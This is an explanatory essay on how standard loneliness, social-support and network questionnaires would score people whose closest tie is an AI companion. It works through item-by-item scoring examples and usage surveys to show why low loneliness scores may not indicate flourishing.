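# Would Social Connection Measures Count People Bonded Mainly to AI Companions as Flourishing?

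## What social connection measures and AI companions are

Social connection measures are survey questions and questionnaires that governments and researchers use to assess people's relationships. They cover how often people see their friends, whether they can get help when they need it, how satisfied they are with their relationships and how lonely they feel. Official interest in these measures has grown quickly. Britain appointed a minister for loneliness in 2018, and Japan followed in 2021. *Social Connections and Loneliness in OECD Countries* reports that almost every member of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, now collects some data on social connection, but fewer than 40% of national surveys include loneliness.

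Researchers wrote these questions with ties between humans in mind. An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not a company sold it for that purpose. Suppose a population reports little loneliness and ample support, and its members' closest ties are mostly to AI companions. They still have colleagues, neighbours and relatives, but most of them turn to an AI first to talk over a bad day, and the AI is what they would miss most. This population might look socially healthy on the usual indicators. It is harder to settle whether its members would be flourishing, meaning that their lives were going well for them and not only that they felt content.

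A person bonded mainly to an AI companion might be a woman who lives alone, works from home and sees her brother twice a year. She talks with her AI companion every evening, tells it things she tells nobody else, and rarely feels lonely.

### Loneliness, isolation and support

Everyday speech would probably call this woman either lonely or not lonely and leave it there. Researchers separate three things.

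Social isolation is having few relationships or little contact with others. The OECD treats it as an objective condition that depends on how often, how long and how widely a person interacts with others. If only human contact counts, the woman is isolated. Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, and she says she feels little of it. A married man with a full diary can still often be lonely.

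Social support is the emotional and practical help that a person receives or believes is available. Much of the research concerns the belief that help is available, since a person can feel well supported for years without asking anyone for help. The woman's companion may give her a good deal of comfort and advice, but it cannot drive her home from hospital.

The OECD defines a social network as consisting of people, and social support as coming from "interpersonal relationships". Taken strictly, this means comfort from an AI is not social support, however much it helps. But survey respondents never see these definitions, so they decide for themselves what ordinary words like "friends" or "someone" cover.

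### Loneliness as a gap

The usual account of loneliness comes from the psychologists Daniel Perlman and Letitia Anne Peplau, who in 1981 described it as the unpleasant experience of having a network of relationships that is deficient in some important way, in number or in quality. Deficient here means deficient by the person's own standard. One can write the idea as a subtraction:

L = D − A

D stands for the relationships a person desires, A for the relationships she believes she has, and L for loneliness. L is D minus A, or zero when A matches or exceeds D. This is a simplification, because a person's whole social life can't be placed on a single scale, and most loneliness questionnaires measure the feeling directly rather than measuring D and A separately. Still, the subtraction shows that a change in either D or A can change loneliness.

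Suppose the woman once wanted relationships worth 8 on some scale and had relationships worth 3, a gap of 5. Her loneliness could fall to 1 if she made human friends and the value of her relationships rose to 7, or if she took up with an AI companion and counted it as worth 4. It could also fall to 1 if her relationships stayed at 3 but she came to want only 4. A researcher who sees only the final score cannot tell which of these changes happened. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, cite a long-standing concern of the sociologist Sherry Turkle that is similar to the last case, that artificial relationships lower people's idea of what a relationship can be.

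The formula also has no term for who or what is at the other end of the relationship, because Perlman and Peplau were defining an experience. An experience can be absent for good or bad reasons, so it is a mistake to read a low L as a description of the person's social life.

### Structure, function and quality

Governments track more than loneliness. The OECD uses a framework, adapted from work by the psychologist Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues, that divides individual social connection into structure (which ties and contacts exist), function (the support they give) and quality (how good or bad they are). The framework also includes communal connectedness, a person's sense of belonging to larger groups. The questions below are typical of those in surveys, with answers the woman might give.

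| Aspect | Sample question | Her likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | How often do you get together with friends in person? | Almost never |
| Function | If you were in trouble, is there someone you could count on for help? | Unclear: it depends on whether she takes "someone" to include the AI |
| Quality | How satisfied are you with your personal relationships? | Very satisfied |

Loneliness does not fit neatly into one row. The OECD groups it with perceived support and relationship satisfaction as a qualitative outcome, in contrast to counts of contacts and hours. More important for the woman's case, the rows can give conflicting results. They often do for ordinary respondents too, since the OECD finds only weak correlations between how often people have contact and how they feel about their relationships. A government that published only satisfaction figures would record her as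 doing well, but if it published only in-person contact, it would record her as badly off even if she were thriving.

### How answers become a score

An item is a question or statement that a respondent answers by choosing from fixed options, for example from 1 for "never" to 4 for "often". A scale is a set of items on the same subject whose numbers the researcher combines, usually by adding them. The Revised UCLA Loneliness Scale, a widely used questionnaire from 1980, has 20 items with four possible answers each, so totals range from 20 to 80. A higher total means more loneliness.

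Adding the numbers works only if a higher number always means more loneliness. To take two invented items, agreeing with "I feel cut off from everyone" indicates loneliness, while agreeing with "I have friends I can talk to" indicates its absence. So the researcher reverse-scores the second kind of item before adding, replacing each answer x with 5 − x. A respondent who picks 4, "often", for the friends item then adds 1 to her loneliness total, the lowest amount possible. Researchers mix the two kinds partly to catch people who tick the same column all the way down the page.

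Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is used to measure. A score can be consistent without being valid, like the reading on a bathroom scale that is always three kilos too high. Validity also depends on who is answering. An arithmetic test with long word problems measures arithmetic among fluent readers, but it partly measures reading among everyone else. Decades of studies support the common loneliness scales, but the people in those studies had human friends, so the scales may not be as valid for people whose closest friend is a chatbot.

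Whether the score is valid also depends on what the researcher wants it for. The woman's low total could be a valid measure of how lonely she feels but a poor measure of how well her social life is going. For most of these scales' history, the two uses produced similar enough results that few people had reason to separate them.

### What counts as an AI companion

Some companies sell companionship directly. Replika gives each user one chatbot that adapts over months of conversation and can play a friend, a sibling or a romantic partner. Character.ai users talk with invented or fictional characters. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five such apps, quotes an app-store listing that offers a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend".

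Most AI companionship seems to happen on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which their makers sell mainly as assistants, rather than on dedicated companion apps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) includes a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. General-purpose systems were the most common choice, at 68%, compared with 5% for AI designed for companionship. A relationship can also start from another use. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people in relationships with AI companions, asked participants why they first sought out the AI and included "productivity support" as a possible answer. A definition that covered only dedicated apps would therefore miss most of this behaviour.

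### How many people have one

Estimates of how many Americans use AI companions vary widely, mostly because pollsters count different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults ever use a chatbot for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Under a broader definition, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of American adult internet users as AI companion users.

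Elon's broad criteria help explain the gap between its 27% and Pew's 4%. According to the methodology for *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) screened about 4,000 people in May 2026 to find 1,000 who qualified. People qualified if they used chatbots at least occasionally and had used one in the past six months for any purpose on a list that ranged from romantic chat to amusement. Amusement was the most common purpose, at 66% of those who qualified, while 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Pew found that 25% of all adults use chatbots for "fun or entertainment", which is close to Elon's total. Elon's 27% is best read as the share who use AI for something other than information and work, and Pew's 4% as closer to companionship in the ordinary sense.

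In other polls, the figure depends heavily on whether it counts everyone who has ever tried an AI companion or only regular users. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of US adults had tried such an app and 8% called themselves frequent users. These results are hard to reconcile with Pew's unless many respondents interpreted "companion app" loosely. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025. About 20% had used an AI companion at least once, but only 7.6% of those did so daily, which is 1.5% of the whole sample. Even that may be too high, because the sample may overrepresent chatbot users. About 93% of respondents had used some kind of chatbot, compared with 58% of the British public in an Ipsos study that the paper cites.

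In the Elon survey, 31% of companion users called the AI a friend, 53% did not, and 15% chose "it's more complicated than that". Companion users were 27% of adult internet users, so about 8% of adult internet users call an AI a friend.

Good figures for AI romantic partners are scarcer. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked with a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Presumably most of these people have a human partner and use the chatbot in addition.

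The same seems true of most young users. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. If both figures describe the whole sample, at least 26% had both. In most countries, users were more likely to give their AI relationship a medium rating than a high or low one.

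### A population that does not yet exist

None of these surveys describes a population bonded mainly to AI, and that population is hypothetical. The closest figure is from Elon's survey, in which 11% of companion users (about 3% of adult internet users) would generally rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family. Even that preference doesn't mean AI is their closest tie. Some individuals do fit the description. One of Elon's respondents wrote that "AI is my only real buddy that won't betray me", and another, isolated by poor health, relied on AI to meet social needs.

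The closest evidence on people bonded mainly to AI companions comes from studies of committed users. Liu and colleagues surveyed 404 adults who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. They read applicants' descriptions of their experience and excluded those who used chatbots only for practical tasks. Even in this group, exploring the technology and being entertained were more common motives than social ones, and the users ranged from dependent but socially fulfilled people to lonely people who used the chatbots moderately. The participants in *Large Language Lovers* are closer to people bonded mainly to AI companions. They rated how warm, comfortable and rewarding their relationship with the AI was, using statements from a satisfaction questionnaire for couples with the AI's name in the partner's place.

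Evidence from such people needs care for two reasons. First, they chose these relationships, and many of those who disliked the experience will have stopped before any researcher reached them. Second, they live among people who mostly bond with other people. What they expect from a relationship, the D in the subtraction, presumably comes in large part from human examples, and people nearby might still help them in an emergency. If most people's closest tie were to an AI, both the expectations and the available help could change, and no study of today's users can show by how much.

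How would people bonded mainly to AI companions score on existing measures, given how the questions are worded and how researchers score the answers? If they scored well, would that show that they were flourishing?

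## How loneliness scales score a person whose closest tie is an AI

A respondent with an AI companion can interpret words like "people", "friends" and "someone" as including the companion or as meaning only humans. Her interpretation can change her score a lot even if her feelings stay the same, and the size of the change depends on the questionnaire.

A hypothetical man makes a simpler case than the woman with the brother, whose few human ties would complicate the scoring. He has an AI companion and no human friends or relatives to call on. He is content with this and never feels lonely.

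### The Revised UCLA scale, item by item

*The Revised UCLA Loneliness Scale* (Russell, Peplau and Cutrona, 1980) has 20 statements, and respondents rate how often they feel the way each one describes. The statements differ in whom they mention.

| Whom the statement mentions | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "People" | 7 | "There are people I can turn to"; "There are people who really understand me" |
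| "No one", "anyone" or "others" | 4 | "No one really knows me well"; "I feel isolated from others" |
| Friends, "those around me" or social relationships | 3 | "I feel part of a group of friends"; "My social relationships are superficial" |
| Nobody | 6 | "I lack companionship"; "I feel left out" |

The man's answers to the six items that don't mention people don't depend on what he thinks an AI is. He doesn't lack companionship, and he can find it at any hour he wants it. One of the six, "I am an outgoing person", is about personality. If we assume he is outgoing, he scores 1, the least lonely answer, on all six.

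The two readings diverge most clearly on the "people" items. Six of the seven describe something good, so the researcher reverse-scores them. When asked how often he feels that there are people he can turn to, the man answers "often" on the wide reading, which adds 1 point to his total, and "never" on the narrow reading, which adds 4. The seventh item, "People are around me but not with me", describes something bad. Since he has no people around him, he can answer "never" and score 1 on either reading. Someone who had colleagues and relatives nearby but confided only in an AI might well answer "often".

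"No one" and "anyone" normally refer to human beings too, but the man has told his companion about every day of the past year, so he might hesitate to agree that no one really knows him well. "I feel isolated from others" describes a feeling instead. Even if he takes "others" to mean human beings, he could answer "never" because he doesn't feel isolated from them.

His total on the full scale could therefore be any of these:

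- **Wide reading throughout:** 20 items × 1 = 20, the lowest score possible.
- **Narrow reading of the six positive "people" items only:** (14 × 1) + (6 × 4) = 38.
- **Narrow reading of every item that mentions anyone, taken as a report of his human ties:** (7 × 1) + (13 × 4) = 59.

In Russell and colleagues' second study, male students scored about 37 on average and female students about 36, with standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) of about 11 and 10. So the same contented man could score as less lonely than almost any student, about average, or lonelier than the great majority. These are extreme cases, because a real respondent would sometimes answer "rarely" or "sometimes" and might read one item widely and the next narrowly. For example, he might count his companion among the "people" he can talk to but not among "the people around me".

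The positive "people" items were added later, because every statement in the original 1978 version described something bad. Russell and colleagues wrote 19 new statements with the opposite meaning, gave them to 162 students, and kept the ten whose answers best matched how lonely the students said they were when asked directly. Six of the seven "people" items were among those ten. They were kept because students who had people to talk to also tended to say they weren't lonely, a link that might be much weaker among people who talk mainly to an AI.

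The other evidence for the scale has the same limit. In a second group of 237 students, those who scored as lonelier tended to spend more time alone each day (a correlation of .41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and more weekend nights alone (.44). If time with an AI companion counts as time alone, the man spends every evening alone without being lonely. Among people like him, time alone would be a poor check on whether the scale works.

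### The shorter scales

Twenty items with four possible answers each are too many for a telephone interview. Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004) cut them to three in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*. They used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and found three groups. They took all their items from the dominant group. Its strongest items were about feeling left out, feeling isolated and being unhappy at being so withdrawn. They thought the wording of the last item was too complex and replaced it with the next strongest, "I lack companionship".

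The three-item scale asks how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. The first two questions mention nobody, and the third mentions only "others". Hughes and colleagues had no reason to think about chatbots in 2004, but their choice of questions removed nearly all the wording that would make a respondent decide whether an AI is a person.

The usual answers are "hardly ever" (1), "some of the time" (2) and "often" (3), so totals run from 3 to 9. The man scores 3. If he took "others" to mean human beings and decided that having no human friends means he is often isolated from them, he would score 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The average among 2,182 older Americans was 3.89.

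Hughes and colleagues also compared scores with facts such as whether people were married, whom they lived with and whether they volunteered. The links ran in the expected direction, but none of these facts explained more than 5% of the variation in loneliness. The scale was therefore a weak guide to a person's ties long before people could form ties with an AI. Hughes and colleagues recommended studying both loneliness and social ties.

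Five of the items in the eight-item version, printed with its scoring rules as the *UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8)*, also don't mention other people. The other three are "There is no one I can turn to", "I feel isolated from others" and "People are around me but not with me". The researcher averages the items instead of adding them. The man scores 1.0 on the wide reading. If he reads the "no one" and "others" items narrowly and answers "often" to both, he scores (6 × 1 + 2 × 4) ÷ 8 = 1.75.

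*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this version in a four-week experiment in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT. The participants, most of whom had never used a companion chatbot, averaged 2.22 at the start, so even on the narrow reading the man would have scored as less lonely than the average participant. Fang and colleagues measured contact with family and friends on a separate scale, where he would presumably have done badly.

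### The De Jong Gierveld scale

The De Jong Gierveld scale has 11 statements in two parts, one for emotional loneliness and one for social loneliness. The *DeJong Gierveld Loneliness Scale* (2019), a sheet for the six-item version, describes emotional loneliness as missing an intimate relationship and social loneliness as missing a wider network. The distinction goes back to the sociologist Robert Weiss, who thought emotional loneliness was more acutely painful (Perlman and Peplau, 1984, *Loneliness Research*). An AI companion seems better suited to relieving emotional loneliness, since it is a single confidant rather than a network.

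The wording of the two parts strengthens this pattern. Several emotional items are about missing people, such as "I miss having a really close friend" and "I miss having people around me". A man who misses nobody answers "no" to these, whatever he takes "people" to mean. Most of the social items are about the people a respondent has, such as "There are many people I can trust completely".

Under the scoring rules in the *De Jong Gierveld Scale* (2021), each answer that indicates loneliness adds one point. A total of 0 to 2 means not lonely, 3 to 8 moderately lonely, 9 or 10 severely lonely and 11 very severely lonely. The man scores 0 on the six emotional items. On the narrow reading he scores a point on each of the five social ones:

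| Social item | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Always someone to talk to about daily problems | 0 | 1 |
| Plenty of people to lean on | 1 | 1 |
| Many people to trust completely | 1 | 1 |
| Enough people he feels close to | 0 | 1 |
| Can call on his friends when he needs them | 0 | 1 |
| **Total, with 0 for the emotional items** | **2: not lonely** | **5: moderately lonely** |

The wide reading lowers his score enough to move him from lonely to not lonely, but not to zero, because a single companion is hardly "plenty" or "many", although it may be "enough". The answer "more or less" counts as a sign of loneliness, so if he gives it because he can't decide whether his companion is "someone", he scores the same as a man with nobody at all.

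The six-item version is stricter. It keeps the "plenty", "many" and "enough" items, so he scores 2 on the wide reading and 3 on the narrow one. The usual cut-off for this version is 2, so he counts as lonely on both readings.

A researcher can report this scale's two parts separately, and "emotional 0, social 5" fairly describes the man on the narrow reading. The total alone is much less informative. A widow would also score 5 if she had plenty of loyal friends but felt empty and rejected, and missed a close friend, company and having people around her.

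### How much of each score is about feeling

Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues argue in *Reclassifying the UCLA 'Loneliness' Scales* that the scales don't all measure the same thing, which would make these differences in wording matter more. In their view, the Revised UCLA scale combines the emotion of loneliness with a person's appraisal of their social network, while the three-item scale measures only the emotion.

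Their first study used answers to the full scale from 21,589 people who had taken an online survey about touch in early 2020. To find the three items that best represented all 20, they compared the total for each of the 1,140 possible sets of three with the full score. The best set combined "I feel isolated from others" with two of the "people" items, about having a lot in common with those nearby and having someone to turn to.

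This new trio explained 85% of the variance in respondents' full scores, while the three-item scale explained 71%. Both figures are inflated because the items in a short scale also contribute to the full score. After a correction for this overlap, they fell to 70% and 59% respectively. The respondents had volunteered, mostly after hearing of the survey through the BBC, and three quarters were women, so they don't represent the public. This matters less for comparing scales than for estimating how many people are lonely.

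Maher and colleagues found roughly the same three clusters of items as earlier researchers, which they interpret as social support, feelings of loneliness and having a community. The new trio leads because it has one item from each cluster, while the three-item scale draws only on feelings of loneliness. This difference matters for AI companions because most items in the loneliness cluster don't mention anyone.

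Their second study tested this interpretation on 352 people recruited in pairs. Most pairs were romantic partners (58%) or friends (30%), and the rest were relatives. Each person answered the questions about themselves and about the other. After correcting for rating errors, the researchers compared both short scales with the plain statement "I often feel lonely" and with a social support questionnaire, which included a question about getting practical help from neighbours. The three-item scale was almost interchangeable with the plain statement, with a correlation of .97. The new trio correlated about equally strongly with the statement (.82) and with support (−.84).

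The single items differed even more. "I feel isolated from others" correlated almost perfectly with loneliness. The two "people" items correlated only .49 and .45 with loneliness, but −.91 and −.81 with support. This suggests that most respondents read "isolated" as describing a feeling and the "people" items as questions about whom they have. If so, the contented man would probably answer "never" to the "isolated" item even if he took "others" to mean only humans.

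Gosling, Colle and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring loneliness*, are more favourable than Maher and colleagues to using the three-item scale in place of the full one. They found that the two scales gave very similar measures of how lonely people are. The results differed more when the researchers used cut-offs to divide people into lonely and not lonely, and the share they counted as lonely varied widely with the cut-off. The disagreement with Maher and colleagues is partly about how much similarity is enough. But a high correlation between the two scales depends on the people tested who feel connected also having friends. For a man who feels connected but has no friends, the scales can give very different scores, however well they agree for other people.

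### How the corrected correlations work

Suppose Anna rates both her own loneliness and her own support. If she is in a bad mood that day, she may rate herself as both lonelier and less supported than usual, which makes the two look more closely related than they are. Careless answers make the relation look weaker. Using two raters corrects for both problems, and *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits* (Mõttus, Realo and colleagues, 2024) explains the correction in full.

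The researcher first correlates Anna's rating of one thing with her partner Ben's rating of the other, across many such pairs. Anna's mood can't inflate this figure because it affects only one of the two ratings. But the figure will be too low, since Ben is an imperfect judge of Anna. The amount by which it is too low can be estimated from how well the raters agree when both rate the same thing. The formula is:

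corrected correlation = √(c₁ × c₂) ÷ √(a₁ × a₂)

Take the three-item scale and the statement "I often feel lonely". Then c₁ is the correlation between people's own scale scores and their partners' ratings on the statement, and c₂ is the same with the raters swapped. The agreement between the raters is a₁ for the scale and a₂ for the statement. With invented values of .25 and .36 for the two cross-correlations and .50 and .32 for agreement, the steps are:

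1. √(.25 × .36) = √.09 = .30
2. √(.50 × .32) = √.16 = .40
3. .30 ÷ .40 = .75

The correction more than doubles the cross-correlations here, which may seem unjustified. One way to check it is to apply it to statements that should be near-perfect opposites, such as "Keep my promises" and "Break my promises", an example from *Loneliness and Personality* (Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues, 2024). Among about 20,000 Estonian speakers, self-ratings on the two correlated only −.65 before correction and −.97 after it. In two smaller samples, the corrected figure was −1.02. A real correlation can't go below −1, but these figures are estimates and can overshoot.

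Corrected correlations are less reliable when raters agree poorly, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance errors. In the study of 352 people, agreement was .47 for the three-item scale, .37 for the new trio and only .17 for "There are people I can turn to". So .97 is best read only as "very high". The uncorrected self-ratings point the same way. The three-item scale correlated .71 with the loneliness statement and −.48 with support, and the new trio correlated .57 and −.61.

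These results are hard to apply to AI companions for two further reasons. Everyone in the study had a human partner, friend or relative who could rate them, but the man has no one who could. The method also treats one rater's private interpretation of an item as error. If a woman counted her AI as someone to turn to and her husband didn't, the correction would remove their disagreement about whether an AI counts, which is what matters here.

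### The same man on two three-item questionnaires

The new trio and the original three-item scale are the same length and share an item, so comparing them shows clearly how the "people" wording affects scores. Both can use answers from 1 for "never" to 4 for "often", which gives totals from 3 to 12. The researcher reverse-scores the two "people" items.

| Statement | Scale | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
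|---|---|---|---|
| I feel isolated from others | Both | Never = 1 | Never = 1, or often = 4 |
| There are people I can turn to | New trio | Often: 5 − 4 = 1 | Never: 5 − 1 = 4 |
| I have a lot in common with the people around me | New trio | Often: 5 − 4 = 1 | Never: 5 − 1 = 4 |
| I lack companionship | Three-item | Never = 1 | Never = 1 |
| I feel left out | Three-item | Never = 1 | Never = 1 |

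On the wide reading, he scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 on both scales, the lowest possible total. If he reads only the two "people" items narrowly, his score on the new trio rises to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, but his score on the three-item scale stays at 3.

He might also take "others" to mean only humans, read the item as a factual question about human contact, and answer that he is "often" isolated. His three-item score would then be 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and his score on the new trio, which contains the same item, would be 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The fair comparisons are therefore 3 with 9, or 6 with 12. In both cases his score is six points higher on the new trio, and the whole difference comes from whether an AI counts among "people".

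Even a score of 6 on the three-item scale would not stand out. Hughes and colleagues used the four-answer format with 229 people in Chicago aged 50 to 67, and the average score was 6.1. A researcher who had only this scale would see a man with no human friends as either unusually free of loneliness or about average in loneliness.

Maher and colleagues recommend the three-item scale to researchers who are mainly interested in loneliness, and their evidence supports this. The scale also suits companion users because a user's score hardly depends on what she thinks an AI is. But for the same reason, the score shows almost nothing about whether she has any human ties. The new trio can reveal that she has none, but only if she doesn't count AIs as "people".

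### Two ways a companion can close the gap

An AI companion could close the man's loneliness gap in two ways. The first is by supplying what he wants. Suppose he wanted someone to talk to in the evenings, and now he has a companion that listens, remembers what he said last week and replies at once. He still wants the same things, but now he feels he has them.

Or the companion could make him want friends less. Perhaps he used to long for them, but after a year of easy conversation with an AI, he finds human company tiring and slow and no longer wants it. The AI could have this effect by filling enough of his evenings, even if he doesn't think of it as a friend.

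Perlman and Peplau note that loneliness sometimes results from a change in a person's social needs rather than in their contact with others. They also report that old people who have been isolated all their lives are less likely to say they are lonely than those who have had more ties, presumably because they expect less. Honigh-de Vlaming, Haveman-Nies and colleagues (2013), in *Loneliness Literacy Scale*, list lower standards for relationships among the strategies that can relieve loneliness in old age, though building up a network is more common. A widower who accepts that no one will replace his wife, for example, may be coping well. But a loneliness score can't show whether a person who wants less from other people because of an AI is better off.

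The score can't show whether the man has gained companionship or come to want less of it. To answer "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?", he compares what he has with what he wants, and he could honestly answer "Hardly ever" in either case. The same problem affects the De Jong Gierveld items about missing people and any item with a built-in standard, such as "enough". A man who has stopped hoping for more can agree that he has "enough people I feel close to" when he has only one.

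Items without such a standard, like "There are people I can talk to", help only partly. If "people" means only humans, a contented man with human friends scores 3 on the three new items and a contented man without them scores 9. But the second man scores 9 whether his AI companion satisfies his wish for company or has removed it. If "people" includes AI companions, all of these men score 3. Repeating the questionnaire every year doesn't help either, because a fall from 12 to 3 on the three-item scale looks the same whether the companion satisfied the wish or removed it.

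Two people could give identical answers on a loneliness scale, one because his AI companion gives him the connection he wants and the other because he has stopped wanting connection. If the companion were shut down, the first would presumably be lonely again within days, while the second might hardly notice. Many users are probably somewhere in between. For some, the companion may widen the gap between the relationships they want and the ones they have, if its constant attention leads them to expect more from human friends than any friend can give.

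### How companion users read the items

None of the studies behind these scales asked AI companion users how they read the items. Russell and colleagues tested American students around 1980, and Hughes and colleagues questioned older Americans in the early 2000s. Maher and colleagues have newer data, but they tested how answers relate to one another, not whom respondents had in mind when they read "people". The most direct way to find out would be a cognitive interview, in which a respondent thinks aloud while answering. Until companion users have been interviewed this way, the wide and narrow readings are possibilities based on the wording, and how many people adopt each is unknown.

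Companion users would probably not all interpret "people" the same way. Those in the Elon University survey were divided over whether to call the AI a friend. Their answers are only a rough guide, because users may apply the word "friend" to an AI more readily than "people". Someone could say that she can call on her friends, meaning her AI, and then answer the next item as if "people" meant human beings.

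If readings do differ, they could also change over time, and average scores would change with them. If 30% of a group of men like the invented one read "people" widely, the group's average on the new trio is (0.3 × 3) + (0.7 × 9) = 7.2. If calling AI companions people becomes normal over the next ten years and 70% read the word widely, the average falls to (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 9) = 4.8. A researcher would report a large drop in loneliness, although none of the men had made a friend or felt any different.

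## How support questions and national surveys would record such a population

Loneliness scales mostly measure how a person feels, while support questionnaires and national surveys also include questions about who is in the person's life. The contented man with an AI companion and no human friends or relatives will usually do worse on these questions, but how much worse depends on a few words in each one.

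### Support questionnaires

The *Multidimensional Scale of Perceived Social Support* (Zimet, Dahlem and colleagues, 1988) has 12 statements, four each about family, friends and "a special person". Respondents rate each one from 1 ("very strongly disagree") to 7 ("very strongly agree"), and the researcher averages the ratings. The special person is someone who is around in times of need, shares joys and sorrows, is "a real source of comfort" and "cares about my feelings". Apart from the word "person", nothing in this description rules out an AI.

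On the narrow reading, the man gives every statement a 1, so his average is 1.0. If he takes the special person to be his companion, he gives those four statements a 7, and his average is (4 × 7 + 8 × 1) ÷ 12 = 3.0. If he also counts the companion among his friends, it is (8 × 7 + 4 × 1) ÷ 12 = 5.0. In the scoring notes, Zimet suggests treating averages below 3 as low support, 3 to 5 as moderate and anything higher as high. The wide reading can therefore move him from the bottom of the low band to the top of the moderate one, and he misses the high band only because of his answers to the family statements.

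He might hesitate over "cares about my feelings", because a user can find an AI comforting without believing that it cares. If he answers 1 to that statement and 7 to the other three about a special person, his overall average is 2.5, which is low. The bands are only a rough guide, since the scale has no population norms and Zimet usually compares group averages. Reporting the three parts separately would help more. A score of 7.0 for the special person and 1.0 for both family and friends shows that the man depends on a single tie, though a man with a devoted girlfriend and nobody else would score the same.

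The Oslo scale is short enough for large health surveys. Its three questions, as printed in *Social support in the general population*, ask how many people are "so close to you that you can count on them" when you have great personal difficulty, how much "interest and concern" people show in what you do, and how easy it would be to get "practical help from neighbors". Totals run from 3 to 14, where 3 to 8 means poor support, 9 to 11 moderate and 12 to 14 strong.

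| Oslo question | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| People to count on | "1–2" = 2 | "None" = 1 |
| Interest and concern from people | "A lot" = 5 | "None" = 1 |
| Practical help from neighbours | "Very difficult" = 1 | "Very difficult" = 1 |
| **Total** | **8: poor** | **3: poor** |

The companion adds five points, but he stays in the lowest band because it doesn't change his answer to the question about neighbours. If his neighbours would readily drive him to a clinic, he could answer "easy" (4) to that question. His total would then be 11 (moderate support) on the wide reading and 6 (poor support) on the narrow one. These bands are even less trustworthy than Zimet's. *Normative values and psychometric properties of the Oslo Social Support Scale-3 (OSSS-3)* describes them as "non-validated", meaning nobody has shown that the cut-offs separate people whose support differs.

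### Counting friends and relatives

Brandeis University's *Lubben Social Network Scale* measures the size of a person's network. Its six-item version has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends: how many the respondent sees or hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Scores for each question run from 0 for "none" and 1 for "one" up to 5 for "nine or more". Relatives are people related to the respondent by "birth, marriage, adoption, etc", which excludes an AI on almost any reading, while the only description of friends is "all of your friends".

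One AI friend adds 1 point on each of the three friend questions, or 3 points out of 30. Researchers commonly treat a total under 12 as a sign of a limited network, so the man falls in that category whether he scores 0 or 3. But some people talk with many AI characters, and having more friends raises the score. A companion app user with no human contacts who regarded five of its characters as friends would get 4 points on each friend question, for a total of 12, which is just enough to avoid the limited category.

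With a single AI companion, the man scores higher on the 12-item version, which also asks about frequency. If he talks to the companion every day, he gets 5 points for how often he hears from his closest friend, and he gets another 5 because it is always available when he has an important decision to make. Adding the 3 points from before gives him 13 out of 60, or 22% of the maximum, compared with 10% on the short version. He gets no points for the remaining friend question, which asks how often friends talk to him about their own important decisions. That question and the matching one about relatives are the only items in these three questionnaires that ask whether anyone relies on the respondent.

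Researchers who study AI users have adapted the Lubben questions in ways that make their results hard to compare. Fang and colleagues told participants in their ChatGPT experiment to consider friends "who live near you and those online". They presumably meant human friends, but the wording makes it easier to include an AI. *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), which is separate from Elon University's survey of the same name, added up two questions about relatives and friends and treated the total as "human social support", although the questions don't say that a friend must be human. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) excluded AI systems from the count in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. A user who considers an AI a friend could therefore report one more friend in the first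 two studies than in the third.

### Questions in national surveys

National surveys rarely have room for a whole scale, so they often rely on single questions. The Gallup World Poll asks people whether they have relatives or friends they can count on for help when they are in trouble. The main official source for Europe, the European Union Statistics on Income and Living Conditions, is a household survey that asks about contact, loneliness and satisfaction with relationships. Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's flourishing index asks people to rate several areas of their lives, including their close relationships.

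| Subject of the question | Could an AI improve the answer on the wide reading? | On the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives or friends to count on (Gallup) | Yes | No |
| Getting together with friends in person (Europe) | Hardly | No |
| Contacting friends by phone, text or internet (Europe) | Yes | No |
| Feeling lonely in the past four weeks (Europe) | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfaction with personal relationships (Europe) | Yes | Only indirectly |
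| Contentment with relationships (flourishing index) | Yes | Only indirectly |

Gallup's question allows only yes or no, so how a respondent interprets it can reverse the answer. Someone who considers the AI a friend may still answer no, because the answer also depends on what trouble they imagine. The man can count on his companion during a panic attack at three in the morning, but not if he breaks a leg.

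A text conversation with an AI companion meets every part of the European definition of remote contact except that the other party has to be a friend or relative. According to the OECD, the contact can be by telephone, text, letter or internet, but it has to be a written or spoken conversation, so "liking" a friend's photo doesn't count. Getting together means spending time with one another, by talking or doing things, and excludes chance meetings, and few people would say they had done this in person with a chatbot.

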